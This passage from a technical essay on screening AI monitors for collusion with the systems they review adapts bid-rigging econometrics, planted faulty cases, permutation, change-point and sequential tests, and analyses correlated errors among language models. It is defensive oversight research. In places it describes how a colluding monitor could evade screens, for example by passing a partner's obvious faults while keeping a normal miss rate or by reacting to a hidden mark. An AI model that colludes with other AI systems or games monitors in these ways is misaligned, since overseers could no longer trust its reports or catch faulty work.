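However, zero may be the wrong benchmark. Giving each contract its own constant forces the residuals on that contract to sum to zero. If three honest firms bid independently and with equal variability, this constraint alone produces a correlation of −0.5 between any two of them. Three was the most common number of bidders, so the −0.52 for firms 2 and 4 may be less remarkable than it looks. An operator who gave each case its own constant would have the same problem, and with four monitors the benchmark would be −0.33.

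### Firms that respond differently to the same costs

Bajari and Ye's second test is for *exchangeability*. If two competing firms swapped costs, they should also swap bids, because costs alone should determine how a firm bids. A firm that bids less aggressively against a partner than against other rivals would break this rule.

In the regression, exchangeability means that distance and capacity have the same coefficients for every firm. An *F-test* checks this by measuring how much worse the regression fits when two firms have to share their coefficients:

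*F* = [(*S*₁ − *S*₀) / *k*] / [*S*₀ / (*T* − *m*)].

Here *S*₁ is the sum of squared residuals with shared coefficients, *S*₀ is the sum with separate ones, *k* is the number of coefficients forced to be equal, *T* is the number of bids and *m* is the number of regressors. Only the pair of firms 2 and 5 failed, with a *p*-value of 0.0041. In 23 independent tests of honest pairs, at least one result that extreme would occur about 9% of the time, so this is not strong evidence.

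There was some reason to suspect collusion because the owner of firm 2 had gone to prison for bid rigging in the 1980s and the owner of firm 5 had paid a fine. Bajari and Ye asked two experienced owner-operators in the industry what profit margins were realistic, then compared three explanations of the bids: competition, collusion between firms 2 and 4, and collusion between firms 2 and 5. Collusion would have implied margins much higher than the experts found plausible, so they calculated a probability of competition close to 1. The tests helped identify which pairs to examine, but those pairs were probably innocent.

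### A model of misses

For monitors, conditional independence means that a given monitor is equally likely to miss problems of the same difficulty, whoever wrote the work. Exchangeability means that if an operator swaps the author names on two planted cases, an honest monitor's score for each case should stay the same.

Let *p* be the probability that monitor *m* misses case *i* when it carries the name of system *s*. A suitable model is

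ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = μ + λₘ*d*ᵢ + *a*ₘ + *b*ₛ + *c*ₘₛ.

The left side is the log odds of a miss, which keeps *p* between 0 and 1. For the terms to be separable, the *a* values must sum to zero, and so must the *b* values. The *c* values must sum to zero for each monitor and for each system.

| Term | Meaning | What it absorbs |
|---|---|---|
| μ | Baseline | How often monitors miss an average case; about −2.2 for a 10% miss rate |
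| λₘ*d*ᵢ | Difficulty of the case, times the monitor's sensitivity to it | A run of hard cases |
| *a*ₘ | Monitor effect | A monitor that is weak or lenient with every system |
| *b*ₛ | System effect | A system whose work every monitor misses more often |
| *c*ₘₛ | Interaction | Extra leniency by this monitor toward this system |

To screen for favouritism within a pair, the operator tests whether *c*ₘₛ is above zero. The other terms keep innocent differences out of *c*ₘₛ, but they can also hide collusion. A monitor that colludes with all five systems raises its own *a*ₘ, and four monitors that all favour one system raise that system's *b*ₛ, so the operator has to check these terms too. *b*ₛ is especially informative on planted cases. The operator chose the names on those cases at random, so if every monitor misses more faults under one name, the system's style or skill cannot be the reason.

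Educational researchers have long used a related model, the *many-facet Rasch model*, to separate the quality of an essay from the strictness of its marker. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies it to language models that rate summaries, with terms for the quality of the summary, the severity of the rater, the aspect under review and the difficulty of reaching the next grade. The usual version has no interaction term. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) criticises the common assumptions that a rater is equally severe toward everyone and that the order of the ratings doesn't matter. A colluding monitor would break the first assumption, and one that began to collude midway would break both. The Rasch tradition, as *Rating the Raters* (2026) explains, treats a poor fit as information about the raters or the items rather than a reason to adjust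 the model, which suits an operator looking for a monitor that doesn't fit.

Monitors can differ so much in leniency that the differences hide other effects. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 language models mark the same 977 Portuguese essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The strictest and most lenient models differed by 219 points on average, yet all 12 had similar correlations with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56. An operator who checked only whether monitors ranked work correctly would not notice such differences. A screen without an *a*ₘ term could flag a generally lenient monitor as a partner of whichever system it reviewed most.

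The closest published model to this one is in *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025). The study had nine language models score one another's answers to 596 prompts. It explained each score by the judge's general leniency, a human score for the same answer, a bonus for the judge's own answers, and a bonus for answers from the judge's model family. Some judges gave both bonuses. The *c*ₘₛ terms extend this approach to every pair, including pairs that have nothing in common.

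### Where the difficulty measure comes from

Spiliopoulou and colleagues show why the human score is necessary. A judge that writes better answers than its rivals should give its own answers higher scores, and a simple comparison would count this as bias. If its answers are worse, the same comparison can hide a real bias. A monitor's miss rates are just as ambiguous when one system's faults are harder to find.

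An estimate of firms' costs may omit a relevant factor. Bajari and Ye's first regressions did not include a firm's experience in the state, and many pairs of firms failed the tests. The researchers described the pattern to contractors, who immediately pointed out that firms need to know the local regulations. After they added experience to the regressions, only the few failures reported above remained.

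An operator can avoid much of this problem by assigning the systems' names to planted cases at random. Suppose that 80% of planted cases are easy and honest monitors miss 5% of them, while the other 20% are hard and honest monitors miss 30%, for an overall miss rate of 10%. If one system's name happens to go on 20 hard cases, an honest monitor will miss six of them on average, and seven or more 39% of the time. But if the operator draws each case at random, an honest monitor has a 10% chance of missing it under every name, so differences in difficulty add noise without biasing the results for any pair of monitor and system.

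Recording the difficulty of each case removes some of that noise, which makes the test more sensitive. The operator can grade each fault's difficulty when creating it, or give the same cases to other monitors and measure difficulty by the share that miss each one. The second method fails if the other monitors are colluding too, so the operator should at least leave out the monitor under test. Spiliopoulou and colleagues similarly replaced the human scores with average scores from a separate family of models, and their main findings barely changed.

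The operator can also use the grades to detect a colluding monitor that keeps its total number of misses normal. In a typical set of 16 easy and four hard cases, an honest monitor misses 0.8 easy and 1.2 hard ones on average. A colluding monitor could pass two obvious faults from its partner and catch all the subtle ones. Its total of two misses would look normal, but over several months the operator could see that difficulty no longer predicted them. To test for this, the operator lets λ differ between systems as well as between monitors.

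This test works only if the cases vary in difficulty. Bajari and Ye prove that if nothing about costs varies in the data, competition and a cartel that excludes some bidders can explain the same bids equally well. Similarly, 20 equally hard cases could still show a high miss rate, but they couldn't show whether the monitor responds to difficulty differently for one system.

### Seven misses out of twenty

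An operator that knows the honest miss rate can test a pair without fitting a model. Testing 20 pairs at once raises the chance of at least one false alarm. The *Bonferroni correction* limits that chance to 5% overall by allowing each pair's test a 0.25% chance.

With 20 planted cases and an honest miss rate of 10%, the probability of seven or more misses is

Σ C(20, *k*) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9²⁰⁻ᵏ, summed from *k* = 7 to 20, which equals 0.0024.

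Here C(20, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* cases out of 20. A threshold of seven misses meets the limit of 0.0025, but a threshold of six, at 0.011, does not. If collusion raises a pair's miss rate to 40%, the seven-miss threshold catches the pair 75% of the time.

| Flag a pair with at least | False-alarm rate | At least one false alarm among 20 honest pairs | Power if colluders miss 30% | Power if colluders miss 40% |
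|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 misses | 1.1% | 20% | 58% | 87% |
| 7 misses | 0.24% | 4.7% | 39% | 75% |
| 8 misses | 0.04% | 0.8% | 23% | 58% |

The stricter rule makes a flag much stronger evidence of collusion. If one pair in 200 colludes and colluders miss 30% of cases, 45% of the pairs that the seven-miss rule flags are colluding, compared with 21% for the six-miss rule. But the 5% limit applies to each month separately, so an honest deployment still has about a 44% chance of at least one false alarm over a year of monthly tests.

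The rule is also sensitive to the assumed miss rate. If honest monitors actually miss 12% of cases, the probability of seven or more misses is 0.67%, almost three times as high as under the assumed rate. An operator who must estimate the honest rate would do better to compare each monitor with its own record on other systems, as the interaction model does.

### Shuffling the names

A *permutation test* makes this comparison without assuming any particular miss rate. If the author's name makes no difference to an honest monitor, shuffling the names among the cases it reviewed should leave the pattern of misses much the same. The operator repeats the shuffle thousands of times and counts how often chance alone links the misses to one name as strongly as the real record does.

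Suppose a month of planted cases, 20 for each pair, produces these misses.

| | System 1 | System 2 | System 3 | System 4 | System 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor A | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Monitor B | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 10 |
| Monitor C | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 8 | 15 |
| Monitor D | 5 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 25 |

Monitor C missed eight of system 5's 20 cases and seven of the other 80. Its odds of missing a case were 8/12 for system 5 and 7/73 for the rest, a ratio of about seven. The other three monitors missed 15% of system 5's cases and 15% of the other systems' cases, so the excess is specific to monitor C. If the operator shuffles the system names on monitor C's 100 cases, system 5 gets eight or more of the 15 misses in 0.18% of shuffles, which is below the 0.25% limit.

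Monitor D missed 25 of its 100 cases, far too many for an honest miss rate of 10%. But the misses were spread evenly across the agents it reviewed, so shuffling the agents' names among the cases would show nothing unusual. The monitor may be weak, or may have learned to be lenient with everyone, like the agents that got used to accepting unchecked work. Either way, the remedy is to retrain or replace it, and looking for a colluding partner would waste time.

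The shuffles should match the way the operator assigned the names. If the operator balanced easy and hard cases across the systems, it should shuffle names only among cases of similar difficulty. If several cases are close copies and carried the same name, they should share a name in every shuffle, because a monitor that misses one will probably miss the rest. With a limit of 0.25%, the decision would depend on only two or three of 1,000 shuffles, so 100,000 shuffles would be safer.

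Cartel researchers have used a similar comparison. *Detecting Bidders Groups in Collusive Auctions* (Conley and Decarolis, 2016) studied tenders in which the bid closest to a trimmed average won, a rule that rewards firms for moving the average together. It compared each suspected group with randomly chosen groups of comparable firms. According to the working-paper version, one test measured how much a group's bids shifted the average, and the other how often its members entered the same tenders. The tests performed well on data from a court case that had revealed which firms were coordinating.

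### Finding when the misses began

A test that starts over each month loses the evidence from earlier months. Suppose one pair has the following record over a year, with 20 planted cases each month.

| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

The seven-miss rule would never flag this pair, even though the monitor missed 29 of 120 cases in the second half of the year and an honest monitor would have missed about 12. A *change-point test* looks for the date when the miss rate changed. It splits the record at each possible date, compares the miss rates before and after, and keeps the date with the strongest contrast.

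Here that date is the end of the sixth month. If the operator had chosen it in advance, the probability that so many of the year's 40 misses would fall in the second half by chance would be about 0.14%. But the operator tested 11 dates and kept the one with the strongest contrast, so the true probability could be as high as 11 × 0.14%, or about 1.6%. For a more exact figure, the operator can shuffle the order of the cases many times, repeat the whole search on each shuffle and count how often the best contrast is at least as strong as the real one. A probability of 1.6% would not meet the limit for a search across all 20 pairs, so the change in rate is better used to date a problem that other evidence has already revealed.

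Economists date cartels in a similar way. *Cartel Dating* studies the European sodium chlorate cartel using a method that estimates both the number of breaks and their dates. It warns that the period for which documents prove an infringement may differ from the period when the cartel affected prices. Likewise, a monitor and a system could have a chance to coordinate long before the misses rise. An operator should therefore not assume that the rise began with an event it has on record.

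A software update can also cause a sudden change, and Sunkavalli's results suggest that this is common. Severity shifted in all five comparisons of an older and a newer model, by as much as 133 points out of 1,000. Giving both versions the same 20 essays was enough to detect four of the shifts reliably, but the smallest, 19 points, required about 100. The operator can similarly test the monitor on a fixed set of planted cases before and after each update. It can also compare the suspect pair with the same monitor's other pairs. An update that makes a monitor more lenient will usually raise its misses on all five systems, whereas coordination with one system should raise them only on that system. This comparison is weaker if the update affected a skill that only one system's work requires.

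### Tests proposed for groups of AI agents

Researchers have begun to propose similar tests for language-model agents, though mainly to find hidden messages. One example is Tailor's *Audit the Whisper* (2025). According to Ghanem's *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (2026), Tailor's detector uses mutual information and requires only the agents' visible behaviour, not access to the models. Ghanem also reports that Tailor tested it in settings without tools and against colluders who could vary their code only within a fixed family.

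Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

*I*(*X*; *Y*) = Σ *p*(*x*, *y*) log₂[*p*(*x*, *y*) / (*p*(*x*)*p*(*y*))].

The mutual information between two variables is zero if they are independent. In the table of misses above, let *X* be whether a case carried system 5's name and *Y* be whether monitor C missed it. The estimated mutual information is 0.073 bits per case. An honest monitor's records also give an estimate slightly above zero, because chance produces some apparent link between *X* and *Y* and the estimate can't be negative. For 100 cases, the average from chance alone would be about 0.007 bits, a tenth of monitor C's figure.

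Ghanem's design is for agents that belong to different organisations, none of which can inspect the others' models. It combines five signals: mutual information, unusual wording, the timing of actions, patterns of tool use, and a permutation test. The permutation test shuffles the agents' identities and measures how many standard deviations the real result lies from the shuffled average. This is the same idea as shuffling the names on planted cases.

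The detector's threshold is set using scores from *control episodes*, in which agents have no incentive to collude. For a false-alarm rate of 1%, the threshold is the score that only 1% of control episodes exceed. An operator could set a threshold this way without a formula for honest behaviour, but would need many honest records, because at a rate of 0.25% only one record in 400 exceeds the threshold. The controls must also resemble the deployment, since a monitor that is honest on easy work may look suspicious when the work gets harder.

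Ghanem also plans to test the detector against colluders that keep changing their code to lower its score while still getting their message through. Some colluders will escape any detector of this kind. If ε is the *relative entropy* between honest and collusive records, a measure of how different they are, then

power ≤ false-alarm rate + √(ε / 2).

When ε is 0.005, no test of those records can flag colluders more than five percentage points more often than it flags honest agents. Planting cases gives an operator some control over what the records contain, which Ghanem's detector lacks because it only observes. Ghanem suggests that a detector could do better if it also sent probes.

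The paper has not yet tested any of this, and the figures in its results tables are placeholders. Its most useful suggestion for monitoring is a way to look for colluders who spread their activity over many sessions so that no single session looks unusual. Ghanem proposes linking each agent's sessions and running a change-point test, or a test that adds up evidence as it arrives, across the whole record. This approach delays detection. For the pair whose misses rose in the seventh month, an operator would have to wait for several more months of results, and faulty work could pass in the meantime.

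## False alarms from honest but similar models

Most of the tests described so far assume that an honest monitor's misses are independent of other models' mistakes, after controlling for the difficulty of each case. Language models violate this assumption even without colluding, because they tend to fail on the same items in the same way. The more alike two models are, the more likely a test of independence is to flag them.

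### How often models make the same mistake

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Across 71 models on one public leaderboard, the rate was about 60%, while random guessing among the three wrong answers would give 33%. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same architecture chose the same wrong answer more often. So did more accurate models, even if they came from different companies.

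Raw agreement exaggerates similarity, because two accurate models agree on most questions simply by being right. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) correct for this with a measure they call CAPA:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Observed agreement is the average probability that two models would give the same answer if each drew its answer from the probabilities it assigns to the options. Expected agreement is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach. If the models give the right answer average probabilities of *a*₁ and *a*₂, and each question has *k* options, expected agreement is

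*a*₁*a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂) / (*k* − 1).

A CAPA of 0 means that the models agree no more than unrelated models would, and the maximum is 1.

Suppose two monitors each flag or pass the same 100 planted cases, and each misses ten, six of them in common. They agree on 92 cases, since both flagged 86 and both missed six. Unrelated monitors with the same miss rate would be expected to agree on 82, so CAPA is (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.56. If their misses were independent, the chance of sharing six or more would be about one in 31,000, so any reasonable test of independence would flag the pair.

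Yet an error correlation of 0.56 is ordinary for leading models that have no reason to collude. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two answers was better. Each model was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, which equals CAPA when there are two options and error rates are equal. The models made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Goel and colleagues found that similarity rose with accuracy across 130 models, even when they compared only models from different developers. Better monitors may therefore produce more false alarms.

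Difficulty explains little of the overlap in models' errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. All nine were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. Their majority vote was right 72% of the time, 22 percentage points below what independent judges with the same error rates would achieve. Difficulty, measured by how much 100 human annotators disagreed about each item, explained only about 7% of that gap. Hossain and colleagues instead measured difficulty by the errors of smaller models. After they adjusted for it, the average correlation among six leading models was still 0.47 on their main dataset.

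The difficulty term in the interaction model will therefore leave much of the shared error in place if people or weaker models grade difficulty. Grades based on the errors of similar monitors would remove more of it but would also hide collusion among those monitors.

Correlations between models' errors can look more alarming than they should because the errors are measured against the same outcomes. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions about events with known outcomes. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, and it was 0.78 after Spiro removed questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. But Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, so two forecasters who said 50% every time would have perfectly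 correlated errors. Some of the 0.77 therefore reflects uncertainty that any honest forecasters would share. Planted cases avoid this problem if all of them are faulty, because the true answer is then the same in every case, and subtracting it from every score does not change the correlation.

### When a monitor shares the author's mistakes

A monitor can also share errors with the system it reviews. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark 39 models' written answers to difficult exam questions without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose errors resembled their own. After controlling for the accuracy of the model under review, the correlation between marks and similarity was still 0.35–0.65, depending on the judge. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct, compared with 67% of a larger Llama model's. On a multiple-choice version of the test,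 the Llama model was more accurate, scoring 51% to the small Qwen model's 41%.

Kim and colleagues trace this to shared errors. A judge that believes a wrong answer marks it as correct when another model gives it. A monitor's record could then look like favouritism toward a related system.

Assigning names to planted cases at random prevents this confusion, because a fault under system 5's name is not one that system 5 made. But an operator who wants realistic cases might take them from each system's own past mistakes and leave the original names on them. An honest monitor that shares a system's blind spots would then miss more faults under that system's name, and the permutation test would flag it. The operator can still use these mistakes if it reassigns them at random among all five names.

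### Monitors that review their own actions

A monitor may also be too lenient because of how the operator presents the work. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on code changes and on actions such as forwarding an email. Each model rated how correct or how risky an action was. In the baseline condition, the action appeared in a new conversation as something the user had submitted. In the other conditions, the model rated the action in the same response that produced it, or in its next turn. The content was the same, so any difference in ratings had to come from the presentation.

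For code, the researchers could check the ratings by running tests. The ratings separated working code from broken code with an AUROC of 0.99 in a new conversation, 0.92 in the next turn and 0.89 in the same response. Ratings rose more for broken code than for working code. The researchers also made models write insecure code through *prompt injection*, which means hiding instructions in material that a model reads. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve the insecure code when it appeared as the model's own earlier work. Letting a model reason more did not consistently help.

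Telling a model that it had written the code made little difference if the code appeared in a new conversation. The bias was also much weaker when a model rated another model's code, even if the conversation presented that code as the rater's own. For example, the AUROC stayed at 0.99 when Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's code under these conditions. Operators can largely avoid the bias by asking for each score in a new conversation.

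An operator who does not do this could draw the wrong conclusion from planted cases. The monitor did not write those cases, so it would score them accurately and still pass faults in code it had just written. A colluding monitor that waits for a secret mark from its partner would also score planted cases accurately and pass faults in real work. Khullar and colleagues conclude that collusion-like failures may not be decisive evidence of scheming, and that ruling out intentional scheming does not rule out such failures.

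### How much self-preference is real

Models can also favour their own work when it appears in a new conversation. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, a 2026 study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias.

Many studies have probably overstated self-preference. A judge that couldn't answer a question may also be unable to recognise a bad answer to it, whoever wrote the answer. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, measured how much of the apparent bias this explains. For questions on which a judge's own answer was worse than a reference answer, they measured the probability that the judge still preferred its own. They then replaced the judge's answer with another model's inferior answer and measured the probability again. They counted only the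 difference between the two probabilities as self-preference.

They applied this comparison to four earlier experiments with 37,448 evaluations. On average, it explained 89.6% of the self-preference that the original methods measured, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant. The remainder varied widely. On a general knowledge test, the small Llama 3.1 8B chose its own wrong answer 35.5% of the time, but self-preference accounted for only 0.3 percentage points of that. For the larger Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 65.4% and 23.3 points.

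An operator can make the same comparison. Suppose a monitor misses 8 of 20 faults by a system built on the same model. If it also misses 7 of 20 equally hard faults by an unrelated system, the monitor is probably just poor at finding such faults. If it misses only 2 of the unrelated system's faults, the monitor needs a closer look.

### Why one agent's record is not enough

*Collusion with Competitive Marginals* studies bidders whose coordination shows up only when a test compares them with one another. In its simulations, six statistics computed from one bidder's record had AUROCs of 0.50–0.55, even after 10,000 rounds. But if the colluders' shared signal persists across rounds instead of being redrawn each time, a single-bidder test can detect the pattern it leaves.

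A monitor can miss faults selectively while keeping a normal miss rate, so the operator has to compare its misses across authors or with other monitors' misses.

Comparisons of agents' behavior will also find correlations between honest agents. One study had 20 models from 19 developers bid in simulated auctions. Each model ran under three prompts, making 60 agents, and none were told to coordinate. The researchers removed the part of each bid that the facts of the auction could explain, then correlated what remained. With low sampling randomness, the average correlation was +0.053 between agents built on the same model (95% confidence interval 0.030 to 0.078) and +0.0001 between agents built on different models.

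These figures are adjusted for all six facts about each order that the agents could see. Adjusting for only two of them raised the correlations to +0.110 and +0.023. An investigator who leaves out relevant facts will therefore find correlations even between unrelated models. The correlation between agents built on the same model weakened as sampling randomness increased, and disappeared at the highest settings.

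A correlation of 0.053 is so small that an operator would need about 1,400 shared items to have a 50% chance of detecting it with Fisher's test at the 5% level. A company that logs 100,000 reviews would detect it almost every time, but would learn only that the two agents run on the same model. The researchers suggest that Spiro's forecasters agreed so closely because competent models all get close to the same right answer, whereas an auction has no correct bid. Monitors are also trying to find the right answer, so their scores will probably correlate much more than these bids did.

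### A threshold that more data does not lower

The study also measured dependence in a real auction market on Ethereum, a public blockchain. Specialised firms called builders assemble blocks of transactions and bid to have their blocks used. The data covered 24 days, 39 builders and 77,684 bids.

If honest bidders were independent, a regulator could detect weaker and weaker collusion by collecting more data. With 20,000 shared auctions, it could flag any pair with a correlation above about 0.026 and keep the chance of any false alarm across the market at 5%. But builders' bids were much more correlated than that, and flagging only 5% of the pairs in the raw data would require a threshold of about +0.91.

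Many of those pairs were one firm bidding under several names, which is legal. When the researchers removed the pairs they could identify as a single firm, the threshold fell to +0.81. It fell to +0.50 when they also removed pairs that bid at nearly the same time, which they assumed shared infrastructure. A screen with a 5% false-alarm rate would need a threshold of +0.50 to +0.81, or 20 to 32 times the theoretical value of 0.026.

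To see whether more data would help, the researchers took 55 pairs that had met in at least 3,000 auctions and varied how many of those auctions they used. The table shows the correlation that only 5% of pairs exceeded.

| Auctions used per pair | Real bids | Shuffled bids |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.910 | 0.153 |
| 300 | 0.902 | 0.085 |
| 1,000 | 0.898 | 0.050 |
| 3,000 | 0.893 | 0.028 |

Shuffling leaves only chance correlations, which shrink as the data grow. The real correlations hardly change, because more data makes the estimate of each pair's dependence more precise without making honest pairs less dependent.

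### Counting independent decision-makers

A conspiracy and a single firm using several names can leave the same evidence, so the researchers propose that regulators count independent decision-makers instead. They measured concentration with the *Herfindahl index*, the sum of the squared market shares. When they counted 40 bidding names separately, the index was 0.066, equivalent to about 15 equal competitors. It rose by 247.5% to 0.228 when they grouped the names into 23 operators, which is equivalent to between four and five equal competitors.

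An operator of AI monitors already knows which company made each model, but names don't show how independent the models' errors are. Hossain and colleagues, like Kohli, use a formula for the *effective number* of judges:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*),

where *n* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. Four monitors with a correlation of 0.56 are worth about 1.5 independent ones. Kohli's nine judges were worth 2.2, and *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) found that a panel of 32 was still worth only about two. If three similar monitors flag an item that a fourth passes, the fourth may be colluding, but the three are much weaker evidence of that than three independent witnesses would be.

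Mixing models of different abilities seems to reduce shared errors more than mixing models from different developers. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and small open ones. Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the effective number of independent models from 1.9 to 3.8. But the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time, so they are better as a control group than as monitors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between language models and models built specifically for grading, so a different design does not guarantee independent errors.

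The auction results apply only loosely to monitors. Builders do not run language models, so the study measured the coupling between models in one setting and the high threshold in another. The figures of +0.50 and +0.81 do not indicate what the threshold for monitors would be. The researchers also did not know whether the remaining pairs of builders were honest, and any conspirators among them could have raised the measured threshold. An AI operator can also assign work at random and plant faults, which removes some of the links that a regulator has to accept. Even so, counting independent monitors seems a sensible first step, because the operator can then judge how much weight to give their agreement before it suspects anyone.

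### How many flagged pairs are colluding

If a proportion *q* of pairs collude, the share of flagged pairs that are colluding is

*q* × power / (*q* × power + (1 − *q*) × false-alarm rate).

Suppose 100 of 10,000 pairs collude. A screen with 90% power and a 5% false-alarm rate flags 90 of them along with 495 honest pairs, so only about 15% of the flagged pairs are colluding. A screen with 75% power and a 0.24% false-alarm rate, like the seven-miss rule when colluders miss 40% of planted cases, flags 75 colluding pairs and about 24 honest ones, which raises that share to about 76%. The table shows how the share changes with the rate of collusion.

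| Share of pairs that collude | 90% power, 5% false alarms | 75% power, 0.24% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 24% |
| 1% | 15% | 76% |
| 10% | 67% | 97% |

Nobody knows which row applies to AI monitors. The stricter screen is much better in all three, because honest pairs outnumber colluding ones.

Shared blind spots can sharply reduce this advantage. If 5% of honest pairs have a blind spot that raises their miss rate to 30%, the seven-miss rule flags 39% of these pairs, which adds about 190 false alarms per 10,000 pairs. The share of flagged pairs that are colluding then falls from 76% to 26%.

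False alarms can rise even if the average miss rate stays at 10%. Suppose the 20 planted cases consist of four cases each of five kinds of fault, and an honest monitor has a 10% chance of being blind to any given kind. It still misses two cases a month on average, but it misses either all four cases of a kind or none, so being blind to two kinds produces eight misses. The chance of seven or more misses rises from 0.24% to 8.1%. Planting 20 different faults would make a far better test.

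### Testing many pairs many times

The Bonferroni correction limits the chance of even one false alarm among the 20 pairs, but it misses more colluders. An operator who can investigate a few innocent pairs could use the *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* instead. It ranks the pairs' *p*-values from smallest to largest and, for a false discovery rate of 10%, compares the *k*th with a threshold of *k* × 10% / 20. It then flags every pair up to the last one whose *p*-value is no larger than its threshold.

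Suppose the three smallest *p*-values are 0.001, 0.004 and 0.009, and the rest are above 0.1. The cut-offs for the first three are 0.005, 0.010 and 0.015, so the procedure flags all three pairs. Bonferroni, with its limit of 0.0025, would flag only one. The 10% is an average across months, and months without flags count as having no false discoveries. If collusion is rare, most of the pairs the procedure flags could still be innocent.

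Neither correction accounts for repeating the tests every month. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) proposes a sequential rule that keeps its false-alarm rate no matter how often the operator checks the results. For planted cases, the operator could start each pair with a score of 1. If honest monitors miss 10% of cases and colluding monitors miss 40%, each miss multiplies the score by 4 and each catch multiplies it by two-thirds. The operator flags the pair when its score reaches 400. An honest pair has at most a 0.25% chance of ever reaching that score, so the chance of any false alarm among 20 honest pairs is at most 5% over the whole deployment. A colluding pair would typically reach 400 after about 20 cases, or one month.

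However, a pair that begins to collude after a year of honest work will start with a score close to zero and take much longer to reach 400. The rule also doesn't protect against a wrong baseline. An honest monitor whose blind spot makes it miss 25% of cases will eventually reach 400, because its score rises on average.

A mistake in building a test can also produce false evidence. Murtuza (2026), in *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents*, analysed an incident in which thousands of AI agents used a small German wiki as a message board. Murtuza tested whether different agents edited the same page close together in time more often than chance would predict. The first version of the test kept only pairs of edits by different agents, then shuffled the agents' names to estimate what chance would produce. Since all 2,286,667 remaining pairs were by different agents, no shuffle could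 produce more such pairs. The test gave a *p*-value of 0.0005, the smallest that 2,000 shuffles can produce.

When Murtuza included all pairs of edits, the result reversed. Edits close together came from the same agent more often than expected by chance, mainly because agents made several edits in a row to their own pages. Yet the agents were coordinating, and almost a third of all edits contained language typical of their messages to one another. The corrected test did not detect this coordination. The original test would have found coordination in any data, and an operator would repeat its error by collecting only a suspect pair's misses and then testing whether that pair was overrepresented among them.

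### Calibrating on honest relatives

The most direct way to allow for shared errors is to set the screen's threshold using honest pairs from the same model family, much as Ghanem's detector uses control episodes. These pairs must also do work similar to the work being screened. In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman (2026) set a detector's threshold for 1% false alarms on one task and got 2.5% or 4.0% on another, depending on which task they started with. They recommend resetting the threshold using honest work from the new task, which requires no examples of collusion.

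Raising the threshold to allow for similar models makes the test less able to detect collusion. Suppose honest pairs from one family miss 20% of planted cases instead of 10%. The seven-miss rule would flag 8.7% of these honest pairs. A ten-miss rule would flag only 0.26%, but it would detect just 24% of colluding pairs that miss 40% of planted cases, compared with 75% under the seven-miss rule. If only some of the operator's pairs come from one family, the operator should calibrate those pairs separately and keep the more sensitive threshold for the rest.

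The greater danger is that the pairs used for calibration may already be colluding. Suppose an operator calibrates on 200 pairs and sets the threshold to flag the ten with the highest miss counts. If the top 20 pairs are all colluding, the screen flags ten of them and no honest pairs, so it seems to work well even though it misses the other ten. If every pair in the family colludes equally, the screen flags 5% of them and treats the rest as normal. The operator can't dismiss this possibility, because models from one family could well share an aim as well as blind spots.

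A threshold calibrated for one model family shows only whether a monitor-system pair is unusual for that family. The operator should therefore also set a maximum miss rate for every pair. If monitors miss twice as many faults in systems from their own family as unrelated monitors do, the operator should stop using them on those systems, whether the cause is collusion or a shared blind spot.

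## Colluders who know they are being screened

The calculations so far assume that colluders do not know they might be tested. Firms that expect scrutiny can arrange their bids to look competitive, and a capable monitor might do something similar with its scores. The best evidence on how well this can work comes from a road-building cartel in the Swiss canton of Ticino, whose written rules even covered what its losing bids should look like.

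### The Ticino agreement

Imhof (2017), in *Simple Statistical Screens to Detect Bid Rigging*, traces collusion among Ticino's road builders back to the 1950s. By the mid-1990s the collusion had become hard to sustain, and in 1998 a price war threatened firms with bankruptcy. That December the firms signed a thirteen-article agreement known as the convention. Imhof, Madies and Huber (2026), in *Swimming in Dark Water*, use the convention's text and the case file to reconstruct what followed. From January 1999 to March 2005, seventeen firms rigged almost every road-building contract in the canton.

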